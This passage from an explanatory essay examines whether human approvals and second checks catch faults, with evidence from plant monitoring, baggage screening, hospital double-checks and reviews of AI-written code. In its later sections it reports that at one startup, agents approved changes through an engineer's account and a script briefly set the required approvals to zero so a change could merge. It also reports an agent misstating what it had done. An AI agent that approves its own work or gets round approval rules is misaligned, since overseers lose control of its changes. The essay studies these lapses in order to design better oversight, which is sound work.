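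*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports a later experiment in which people who shared the monitoring caught 25 percent fewer automation failures than people working alone. A pair's combined score was no better than one person's. The 25 percent drop alone doesn't explain this. If one person working alone catches 60 percent of failures and each member of a pair catches 45 percent, the pair should still catch about 70 percent if their misses are independent. The members of a pair probably missed many of the same failures, though a small experiment could also fail to detect a modest advantage.

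When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they did about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) similarly reported that people relied less blindly on an automated aid when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A company that judges approvers by response speed probably won't get the same benefit.

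An approver usually starts after the author has finished, so the closest experiments are those in which one person checks after another. Cymek and Dietrich Manzey ran two of these in 2022, again in a simulated chemical plant. When the second person couldn't see the first one's verdicts, neither of them reduced their effort. When the second person could see the verdicts, and the verdicts were nearly always right, the second person checked far less. The pairs still caught more defects than people working alone.

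Loafing was weaker when participants had only one job. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched noisy images, modelled on mammograms, for a letter E. One image in ten contained at least one. Pairs found 71 percent of the letters when the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks. People working alone found 40 percent, so two of them searching independently would have found about 64 percent between them.

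In Cymek's second experiment, second inspectors saw marks they believed came from a partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone, but only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. The marks stopped for the last quarter of the images, as if the partner had become tired, and second inspectors then found about as many letters as people working alone. Across the whole experiment, they also raised fewer false alarms. An approver's day is more like the chemical plant than the letter search, because she also has her own work to do.

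The second person's effort also depends on how good the first one seems. In an experiment Cymek describes, people who checked a document after somebody else spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker was highly reliable, but not when that checker was less reliable. In other experiments, people worked harder to make up for a weak partner. Mei is therefore more likely to relax her checking with Ravi, whose changes are usually fine, than with a new colleague who makes mistakes every week.

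### Looking without seeing

An approver can also lose attention without any visible drop in effort. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students each inspected 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The others believed a robot arm had already inspected the boards, and saw red marks where it had supposedly found defects. The marks were correct for the first 240 images, but the robot missed five defects in the last 80.

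Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered about the same area of each image with the mouse, took about the same time, and said they had tried hard.

Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students in the robot group kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it uncovered. The researchers inferred this from the missed defects because they did not measure attention directly. The rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the result. Over the first 240 images, every unmarked area these students inspected was sound, so they had reason to think unmarked defects were very rare.

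The robot and a student together still did better than a student working alone, missing fewer than 2 of the 96 defects compared with about 19. The second check lost much of its value, but the robot's accuracy more than made up for it.

If attention can drop while search time stays the same, a log of how long an approver had a change open can't prove that they were checking it.

### Taking less care because somebody will check

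The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for risk compensation in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that American drivers responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, so fewer occupants died but more pedestrians did, and total deaths hardly changed. Other researchers have disputed this ever since. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied seat-belt laws in 2003 and found that belts reduced deaths, with no significant evidence that drivers who wore them drove less carefully.

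Even if authors take less care, review may still be worthwhile. Suppose Ravi would release 10 harmful changes a year without a reviewer. If Mei catches half of the harmful changes he submits, he would have to submit more than 20 a year for the shop to be worse off than with no review. If she catches only a fifth, the threshold drops to 12.5. Review backfires when the number of harmful changes an author submits grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the share that the approver catches. Approving without checking is dangerous because *c* falls while Ravi continues to trust the review.

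The inspection experiments show little sign of this carelessness. In Cymek's 2024 experiment, the first inspectors knew somebody would see their marks and, if anything, spent longer on each image than people working alone. Cymek also describes a simulated ultrasonic test of copper parts, in which people who knew a second inspector would follow found as many flaws as people working alone. But these people were looking for faults, not writing code, and they were working with strangers, while Ravi has had months to learn how much Mei catches.

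### More guards, less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might produce less security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists his three reasons:

1. Common-mode error: a single failure defeats several safeguards at once, as when one of the guards is working for the thieves.
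2. Social shirking: each guard leaves the work to the others.
3. Overcompensation: people who feel better protected take bigger risks.

The risk from corrupt guards can be serious even if nearly all guards are honest. If each guard has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being corrupt, a plant with 20 guards has a 2 percent chance of employing at least one who is, and a plant with 60 has a nearly 6 percent chance. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her.

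Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three reasons, including common-mode error. Such a simulation can show that the argument is consistent, but not how often real guards behave that way.

In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) described more ways that extra security could backfire, such as weakening the guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. He cited interviews suggesting that this had happened at some American plants. But he pointed out that these arguments show only that the size of the force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

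Bunn's reply seems right. The case against extra approvers is also weaker than the case against extra guards, because a guard can open a gate, while an additional required approver can only refuse. Raising the quorum from one to two therefore gives a corrupt insider no new power to release a change. Extra approvers can still lead to shirking and overcompensation, as extra guards can.

### Faults too rare to notice

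The low-prevalence effect comes from experiments on visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for target objects in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) gives the usual explanation that people who rarely find a target need stronger evidence before they report one and stop searching sooner. They therefore also raise fewer false alarms, so an approver who has stopped noticing faults may seem easy to work with.

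Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade-press report on research by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe, readers of breast scans missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic, but 12 percent of the same cancers in a setting where cancers were common.

People miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. They also had less practice recognising the rarest items, which probably explains some of the gap. A change with a 1-in-2,000 (0.05 percent) chance of disaster is in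 the rarest group.

Many of these misses may be slips of the hand. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), 20 people searched 1,400 pictures for a tool among other objects. Half of the people could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
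| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before correcting their answers, people in the second group had missed about as many tools as people in the first. They had seen many of the tools but had already pressed "absent" out of habit.

An approval system can allow for this by waiting a few minutes between the approval and the release, so that Mei can withdraw her approval. The delay should help most with quick, repetitive decisions, such as small price edits or the permission prompts of coding agents, which researchers tested in a 2026 trial. It will do less for a 600-line change. Fleck and Mitroff, whose participants took under three seconds per picture, doubted that hasty answers explained why radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, miss things.

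Other remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only bursts of common targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, but they also increased false alarms.

Making faults rarer is still worthwhile. Suppose better tests reduce bad changes from 100 to 20 in every 1,000, and Mei's miss rate rises from 19 to 31 percent, as in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment without corrections. She catches a smaller share of them, but about 6 bad changes get past her instead of 19.

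### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have the best field evidence on second checks, because researchers can watch nurses directly. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a dose before the first one gives it. In an *independent* check, the second nurse works from the doctor's order without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a *primed* check, the first nurse reveals some of the answer, for instance by saying "this is 250 milligrams of paracetamol, can you check it?" The second nurse then tends to look for confirmation. Ravi's title, "Add cost tags", primed Mei in the same way.

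In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients at a children's hospital in Sydney. A reviewer who didn't know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared each one with the patient's records.

| | Policy required a double check | Nurses could choose |
|---|---|---|
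| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses with a complete double check | 3,332 | 416 |
| Independent double checks | 36 | 7 |
| Errors per 100 doses, double-checked | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, others | 71 | 37 |
| Odds of an error with a double check, relative to without | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

The hospital's policy explained at length, with a flow chart, that checks had to be independent. Nurses almost always did the required check, but only about 1 percent of the doses that needed one got an independent check. The required checks had no detectable benefit. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which came to an estimated 133 hours a day and A$2.7 million a year across the hospital.

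Required double checks may have reduced errors even though the study detected no benefit. Only 231 doses in the required group went without a complete double check, so the comparison is imprecise. The range in the table runs from a 35 percent reduction in the odds of an error to a 21 percent increase, and it includes the 29 percent reduction found among doses where nurses could choose whether to double-check.

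Priming can't be the whole explanation either, because nearly all of the voluntary checks were primed too. Nurses may be looking for an answer when they choose to ask for a check, and for a signature when the check is required. But the nurses who chose to double-check were also less likely to be multitasking. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for that and twelve other factors, but couldn't adjust for every reason a nurse might have for asking.

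The wider research is thin. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies and rated only three as good. One of these, in a Finnish hospital, linked double-checking to 56 percent lower odds of an error. Another reported only how often nurses followed the procedure.

The third was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses and deliberate errors. All the pairs who had to double-check noticed a wrong drug, compared with 54 percent of the others. Only 33 percent noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9 percent of the others. The two groups handled different drugs, which may explain some of the difference.

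Koyama and colleagues also describe an older trial, which they rated as fair, covering 129,234 doses on three wards. The error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. If a check took as long there as in Sydney, the second nurses spent about 124 hours for every error they prevented. The actual time per prevented error may be lower, since the researchers relied partly on voluntary incident reports and probably missed many errors.

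Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient, not that double-checking fails. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should keep using independent checks selectively. An Italian survey, *Medical error in neonatal units*, weakly supports that advice. Units that double-checked the preparation of only their most dangerous drugs seemed to detect more errors than units that checked everything, but the results were self-reported.

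Telling people to check independently evidently isn't enough. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse check the dose against the original order and look at the first nurse's work only after finishing. Software can enforce that sequence more easily than a hospital ward can. It could ask Mei how many products marketing wants to discount, and hide Ravi's ticket and command until she has typed 38.

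### What researchers have shown in software teams

The trial at Meta is direct evidence of diffusion of responsibility in software teams, but it measured how quickly people reviewed changes, not how many faults they found. The evidence for the other three mechanisms comes mainly from chemical plants, baggage scans and hospital wards, so applying it to software teams requires inference.

Review records can't show whether Mei was loafing or had stopped expecting faults, because she would approve without comment in either case. Rahman and colleagues found fewer comments per file in larger changes, but that isn't evidence of loafing either, since a reviewer with no partner would also run out of attention.

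The low-prevalence effect is probably the safest of the three to assume, because it doesn't depend on how colleagues feel about each other and serious faults are rare in most teams' changes. But the size of the effect could be quite different in code review, because reading code is slower than looking for a hammer in a picture, and a reviewer has to work out what the code does as well as spot something odd.

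A team can look for risk compensation in its own records. If authors have begun to rely on reviewers to catch their mistakes, more of their changes should fail the automatic tests on first submission in the months after the team introduces compulsory review. The team would have to keep the tests the same over that period and allow for any change in the kind of work people were doing.

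## Testing whether approvals are real

Someone who has to judge an approval process that is already running can start with the cheapest evidence and move to the most expensive:

1. Match every change that went live to a valid approval, as an auditor would.
2. Look through the records for signs of rubber-stamping, to decide where to test.
3. Trace past incidents back to the approvals that let them through.
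4. Have somebody review a sample of old changes again without knowing the verdict.
5. Plant faults and count how many the approvers catch.

A process can pass the first check even if people didn't make all the approval decisions. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) ran the check on Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. All 263 changes merged into the company's main code after 3 October had a valid approval and a passing test. But for 71 of them, the only approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions and left others to the agents, and nobody recorded which.

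### Signs in the records

Review time should grow with the size of the change. Herrington's *The Math Doesn't Work* describes one team's dashboard, where changes under 200 lines averaged 15 minutes in review and changes over 1,000 lines averaged 20 minutes. A difference that small is a good reason to examine the approvals of the large changes more closely, though some of those changes may only have renamed things.

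A longer time from submission to approval doesn't necessarily mean a more careful review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but approvals also rose from 30 to 37 percent of reviews, and comments per review fell by 22 percent between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews. The study had no measure of the code's quality, so the reviewers may have become careless or the agents may have improved.

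While trying to shorten the wait for reviews, Meta (2022) also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change, because rubber-stamping would reduce it. This is a better measure than waiting time, but the circuit-board experiment showed that people can look without checking.

A high approval rate proves little unless you know how many changes were bad. If 2 percent of a team's changes are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 98 percent of all changes and a reviewer who never looks approves 100 percent. Even the perfect reviewer has a 13 percent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of approving 100 changes in a row. It helps to count refused changes and changes that authors altered after a review, but the records miss some objections. At Bashi AI, a reviewer approved two changes on condition that somebody fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes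 were merged without the fix.

The wording of comments is also a weak sign. According to *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), general measures of wording may miss the average drift towards approval because it is so small and reviewers' styles differ so much. Comparing each reviewer's comments with their earlier ones works better.

An approval at 3 a.m. may come from a stolen account, an exhausted engineer, or a colleague in another time zone. The on-call rota will explain many of these approvals. Accepting a false approval is a more serious error than questioning a real one, because an agent using an engineer's account at 3 p.m. looks exactly like that engineer.

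When two people always approve each other's changes, an auditor can compare how often they are paired with what chance would produce. If the system assigns Ravi's 50 changes at random among five colleagues, Mei should get about 10. If she approved 40, somebody is steering them to her. The reason may be collusion, or she may be the only other person who understands the payment program. A third person can re-review some of the pair's changes to check for collusion. In a three-person company, frequent pairs are unavoidable.

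### Going back over old approvals

For each serious incident, the investigator should find the approval and ask whether the fault was visible in what the approver saw. The fault wasn't visible to the approvers at Citibank, so telling them to concentrate would not have fixed much. If the fault was plainly visible, the investigator should check how long the approver looked at the change and how many others she approved that day.

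Testing whether approvals are real is slow work. For *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022), three analysts went through 3,261 candidate pull requests from 77 projects and found 224, about one in 15, with bugs that reviewers had missed.

Incidents also show only the failures. Knowing that most of the approvals behind a company's incidents took under five minutes is no help if most of its good approvals did too. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) avoids this problem by comparing 516 reviews that caught a security fault in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, with 374 that missed one. According to the summary in *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024), longer reviews caught more faults, and reviews of changes spread over many folders missed more. These counts don't give a catch rate, because nobody can count the faults that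 are still undiscovered.

A blind re-review can estimate a reviewer's catch rate. Suppose Owen re-reviews a random sample of changes that Mei reviewed. He sees the version she first received, without her name, comments or verdict. If he finds ten real faults and her review caught seven of them, her estimated catch rate is 70 percent. This estimate is too high, because both reviewers tend to miss faults that are hard for everyone to find, and those faults are never counted.

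### False threats on the X-ray screen

A *seeded fault* is a known error that somebody plants to see whether a checker finds it. Airports, which have the most practice with seeded faults, use *threat image projection*, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects something, and the machine immediately shows her whether the threat was false. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the added picture.

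Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million of these images, which 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. The machines were set to add an image to 2.9 percent of bags. Screeners caught fewer than 90 percent of the images at first, and the rate rose over the four years. The airport also sent people through with real prohibited items. Screeners caught those items in 79 percent of 1,184 tests, a lower rate than for the projected images.

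Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images still had almost 50 percent higher odds of catching the real item. So the images are useful for comparing screeners, or one year with the next, but they overstate how many real threats a screener would find.

One reason is that some images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of images and found visual flaws in 24 percent, implausible scenes in 26 percent, and at least one of the two in 34 percent. Screeners may also have learned to recognise old images, which Buser and colleagues couldn't separate from real improvement.

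A screener told that a bag contains no projected threat may also relax and assume the bag is safe, so Buser and colleagues recommend continuing the tests with real items.

### How many faults to plant

Suppose a team's approvers catch 24 of 30 seeded faults. Their observed rate is 80 percent, but another 30 faults might have given a different result. A 95 percent interval contains the true rates *p* that are compatible with the observed rate *r* in a test of *n* faults. Its ends are the two solutions of

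|*r* − *p*| = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For *r* = 0.8 and *n* = 30, the solutions are 0.63 and 0.90, so the approvers may be missing anywhere from one fault in ten to more than one in three.

Approvers who catch 90 percent of faults would catch all 30 about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰), so even after a perfect score, a true rate only slightly above 90 percent remains plausible. As a rule of thumb, if approvers miss none of *n* faults, their true miss rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. Showing that they miss fewer than 1 in 100 would take about 300 faults without a miss.

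Suppose the company would accept a catch rate of 90 percent but not 70. It can set a pass mark, and the binomial distribution gives the chance of each mistake:

| Faults planted | Pass mark | Chance that 70% approvers pass | Chance that 90% approvers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 15% | 26% |
| 20 | 18 | 4% | 32% |
| 30 | 26 | 3% | 18% |
| 40 | 34 | 2% | 10% |
| 50 | 41 | 4% | 2% |

Forty faults is a reasonable minimum. Comparing two groups takes more, because both results are uncertain. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 70 and 90 percent, the company needs about 62 faults for each group.

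These figures assume that the faults are different from one another. Planting the same fault 40 times tests whether people can recognise that fault.

A team that reviews 400 changes a month and plants faults at the airport's rate would plant about 12 a month and reach 40 in three and a half months. If it reviews only the 20 most dangerous changes, the same rate gives one fault every seven weeks or so, and the test would take more than five years. That team should hold an announced exercise instead, with perhaps 40 faulty changes among 80 sound ones. Reviewers will be more alert than usual, so the result will be closer to their best performance than to their usual performance.

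In either kind of test, an approver who rejects everything would catch every seeded fault, so the tester also has to count how often approvers reject sound changes.

### What can go wrong

A faulty change submitted to test reviewers can reach production if the tester has to remember to remove it. In 2010, Slovak border police hid two batches of plastic explosives in a passenger's luggage to test sniffer dogs. A dog found them, but the handler removed only one batch before leaving for another job, and the other flew to Dublin (The Irish Times, *Slovakian comedy of errors*). Before submitting a faulty change, the tester should add its fingerprint to a list of changes that the release system blocks, even if they are approved. She should first test the block with a harmless change.

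The test can also cause an emergency. At Atlanta's airport in April 2006, a screener spotted what looked like a bomb, but the software failed to display its usual message, "This is a test", as Schneier (2006) describes in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*. Officials closed the checkpoints for two hours, and at least 120 flights were affected, according to AviationPros. Someone with the list of planted faults should be on call throughout the test.

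Seeded faults tend to be easier to spot than real ones, partly because people inventing them think of obvious mistakes. The best source is the company's own incidents and near misses, rebuilt with different details. The US Transportation Security Administration replaces test images that nearly every screener catches and checks whether those often missed are unrealistically hard, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images when the average score approaches 90 percent.

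Approvers will learn the pattern if the faults always come from the same account or arrive in the same week. TSA's undercover tests had this problem because airports struggled to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. When TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had with local testers. A company should have someone outside the team choose the faults and the dates, and have the usual authors submit them.

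Testing reviewers can also cause resentment. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the people who maintain Linux, without asking anyone's permission. A senior developer asked the project to stop accepting the university's work, and 85 developers helped to re-review its earlier contributions, according to reader comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). None of the planted faults reached the main version of Linux, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. The volunteers still lost a great deal of time to the experiment.

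An employer can avoid most of this by telling approvers that tests happen, but not when, and by revealing each test as soon as the approver has decided. Managers should see the team's total and not individual scores, which are too unreliable to justify punishing anyone. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone. Reaching that level took between 159 and 324 images per screener, and few approvers will see that many seeded faults in a career.

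### When the approvers fail

If a team catches 18 of 30 faults, its true catch rate is probably between 42 and 75 percent. The 12 misses are the most useful part of the result, because where they occurred suggests what to change.

If approvers missed faults mostly on busy days, they have too many changes to approve, and the team should require approval for fewer of them.

Misses in large changes are a reason to make changes smaller. Some reviewers already insist on this for AI-written code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), one reviewer says they no longer review broad generated rewrites in one pass and ask for smaller stages.

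Sometimes approvers read a change carefully and still miss the fault, as Mei might miss one database among 40 labels. These approvers need a better display, such as a summary of everything the change will delete. The team can then test whether the summary helps by planting similar faults with new details.

When the misses cluster around one approver or one pair, rotation may help, provided the replacements know the system. Yu and colleagues suggest rotation and a second look at any long run of approvals by the same person. Rotation can also give people a break from the task. The EU limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a stretch, but the right interval for approving code is unknown. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that even for screeners, researchers know little about how performance changes over time.

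It's best to make one of these changes at a time and test again after each. If the team cuts the queue and improves the display in the same month, it won't be able to tell from a better score which change to keep.

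## When an agent writes the change and a person approves it

An engineer who instructs an agent and then approves its work may be the only person who has judged the change. An organisation therefore has to check how many people judged a change before it asks how carefully the approver read it.

### Counting the people

Suppose an agent writes the kettle discount, and Ravi again asks for the category code KT, which covers all kitchen products. He approves the agent's code because it does what he asked. He can catch the agent's mistakes but is unlikely to catch his own. Mei could catch both by checking the code against marketing's message.

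Suppose Ravi asks an agent for changes and 100 of them are harmful, 40 because he asked for the wrong thing and 60 because the agent carried out a sound request badly. If Ravi reviews them and catches half of the agent's mistakes but none of his own, 70 get through. If Mei reviews them instead and catches half of all the faults, 50 get through. If both review them and Mei still catches half of the faults Ravi misses, 35 get through. Ravi's review is still useful, but it is closer to an author rereading his own work than to a second approval.

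GitHub applies this principle to its own coding agent, Copilot. If a team requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for a change can't provide one, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Copilot can also review changes, and since September 2026 a team can count its approval towards the required number, though this setting is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). A team that requires one approval and turns this setting on no longer needs a second person to approve the change.

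Teams that use other agents have to set up their own rule. At Bashi AI, the startup where agents approved changes through the technical lead's account, no agent had an account of its own. Of the 263 changes that Manji checked, 192 had a valid approval from another engineer's account, and Manji's agents had opened 185 of those. In principle that is the right arrangement, since one person directs the agent and another approves its work. But one of the two engineers said that review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review, while the engineer checked their findings and decided whether to post the review. An engineer who checks only the agents' findings will tend to miss any problems the agents overlooked.

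Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from a list of people. Agents also shouldn't be able to change the approval rule. At Bashi AI, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change, and restored the number ten seconds later.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests on public GitHub projects, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had called on the agent. The comparable share for human-written pull requests was 21.5 percent. Independent review looks more common for agent code than for human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less common if the developer counts as an author. Under a two-person rule, the developer should count as an author.

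### One dangerous command in each session

Many coding agents ask their user for permission before they run a command. Anthropic, which makes one of these agents, Claude Code, tested how well people answer these prompts and reports the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

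Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, a model that allows or blocks each command before it runs. The check blocked 937, or 89 percent, and its block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

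The automated check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people refused 6 that the check allowed. The other figures follow from these:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the company relied on people alone, 910 dangerous commands would get through. The automated check alone lets 116 through, and using both lets 110 through, so adding a person stops only six more.

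If the person and the check had failed independently, both would have missed about 100 of the same commands (910 × 116 ÷ 1,053). They both missed 110, which is close to that, but people caught far fewer of the check's misses than independence would predict. People refused 13.6 percent of all the dangerous commands, so they should have refused about 16 of the 116 that the check allowed. They refused 6, and so few refusals would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Eckhardt and Lee's variation in difficulty would explain this, since a command that looks harmless to a model may look harmless to a person too.

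If each session had 50 prompts, people answered more than 52,000 prompts to make those six refusals, or almost 9,000 for each dangerous command that only a person stopped.

### How far to trust the trial

Anthropic ran this trial on its own product and published the results while announcing that the automated check would become the default for most customers. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent, and Anthropic didn't publish how many safe commands its check would have blocked in the trial or how many the testers refused.

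The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it, so a developer might take more care with her own company's database. The usage figures show little sign of this, though they could reflect good judgement as well as carelessness. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and most of the commands they approve are probably safe. But by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

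Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the fall from 17 to 5 percent compares different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomly chose when each tester saw it. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the fall reflects who they were rather than fatigue. The rarity of dangerous commands probably also lowered the scores, as it does in baggage screening.

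Anthropic also reports that, among real-use sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the trial's, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that auto mode's check still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He wanted independent confirmation of the announcement's separate claim that the check stops attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads.

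Despite the results of its trial, Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The advice is consistent with those results because a permission prompt is one of dozens of interruptions during other work, whereas deleting a production database can be a single decision, made slowly with a summary of the effects at hand. The trial didn't measure how well people make such decisions. Under a two-person rule, a user who follows this advice still needs someone else's approval.

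### What public records show

Most of the research on agent-written code concerns pull requests, where the approver sees a finished change instead of a single command. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the reviews of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects:

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
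| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| By agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| By agents and people | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| By people only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

People took part in about 16 percent. Of the 12,975 pull requests with any review, agents alone reviewed 59 percent, agents and people together 31 percent, and people alone 10 percent. (One passage of the study gives 40 percent for the mixed group, but its counts give 31.)

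These figures overstate neglect because Duma and colleagues classed a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had read and silently approved it. Low human involvement also isn't limited to agent-written code. In projects with both human and agent authors, people took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of agent-written pull requests and 30.8 percent of human-written ones.

The content of the comments differed, though. In those projects, 26 percent of human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2 percent on human-written ones. Instructing an agent isn't the same as judging its code, and the remaining comments include "thanks" and "LGTM" (looks good to me), so less than 74 percent of the comments evaluated the change.

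Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. When people reviewed human-written code, 31 percent of their opening comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something, compared with 17 percent when they reviewed agent-written code. Reviewers were nearly three times as likely to suggest a change without asking a question or naming a weakness when the code was written by an agent.

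Conversations about agent code also ran 11.8 percent longer, which could mean closer scrutiny or more time spent managing the agent. In one, the agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, but said it couldn't create one only after the reviewer asked where it was. People's comments led directly to a related code change in 17.5 percent of conversations about agent code and 47.6 percent of those about human code. These figures overstate the difference, because two-thirds of the conversations about agent code continued with a reply from the agent, and some of these led to changes later.

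Studies disagree about whether oversight is getting better or worse. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, the same as for human-written ones. But in the data that Yu and colleagues used, people approved 28 percent of agent-written pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42 percent in the last tenth, while their requests for changes halved. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over that period. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* found that approval still rose with reviewers' experience after allowing for the date and the size of the change, but it draws on the same collection of pull requests, so it isn't independent confirmation.

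Both findings could be true, since one is about whether anyone reviewed the change and the other is about what the reviewers did. More changes may now get a human review, but that review may be less demanding than it used to be.

### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers describe themselves as stricter with agent code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests:

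| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are usually enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Reasoning through the critical cases oneself is usually enough | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change with a part they couldn't verify in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve it and note the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

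Unclear ownership was also a more common reason to pause a review of AI-written changes (29.3 percent) than of human-written ones (14.6 percent). Respondents explained that a human author can usually defend a design choice, but a reviewer of generated code may have to work out the reason for it alone.

These are self-reports, and the review records suggest the opposite. People may overestimate their own care. They may also mean what they say but lack the time, since 77.8 percent of the same respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reported having more pull requests to review.

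### One company doubles its output

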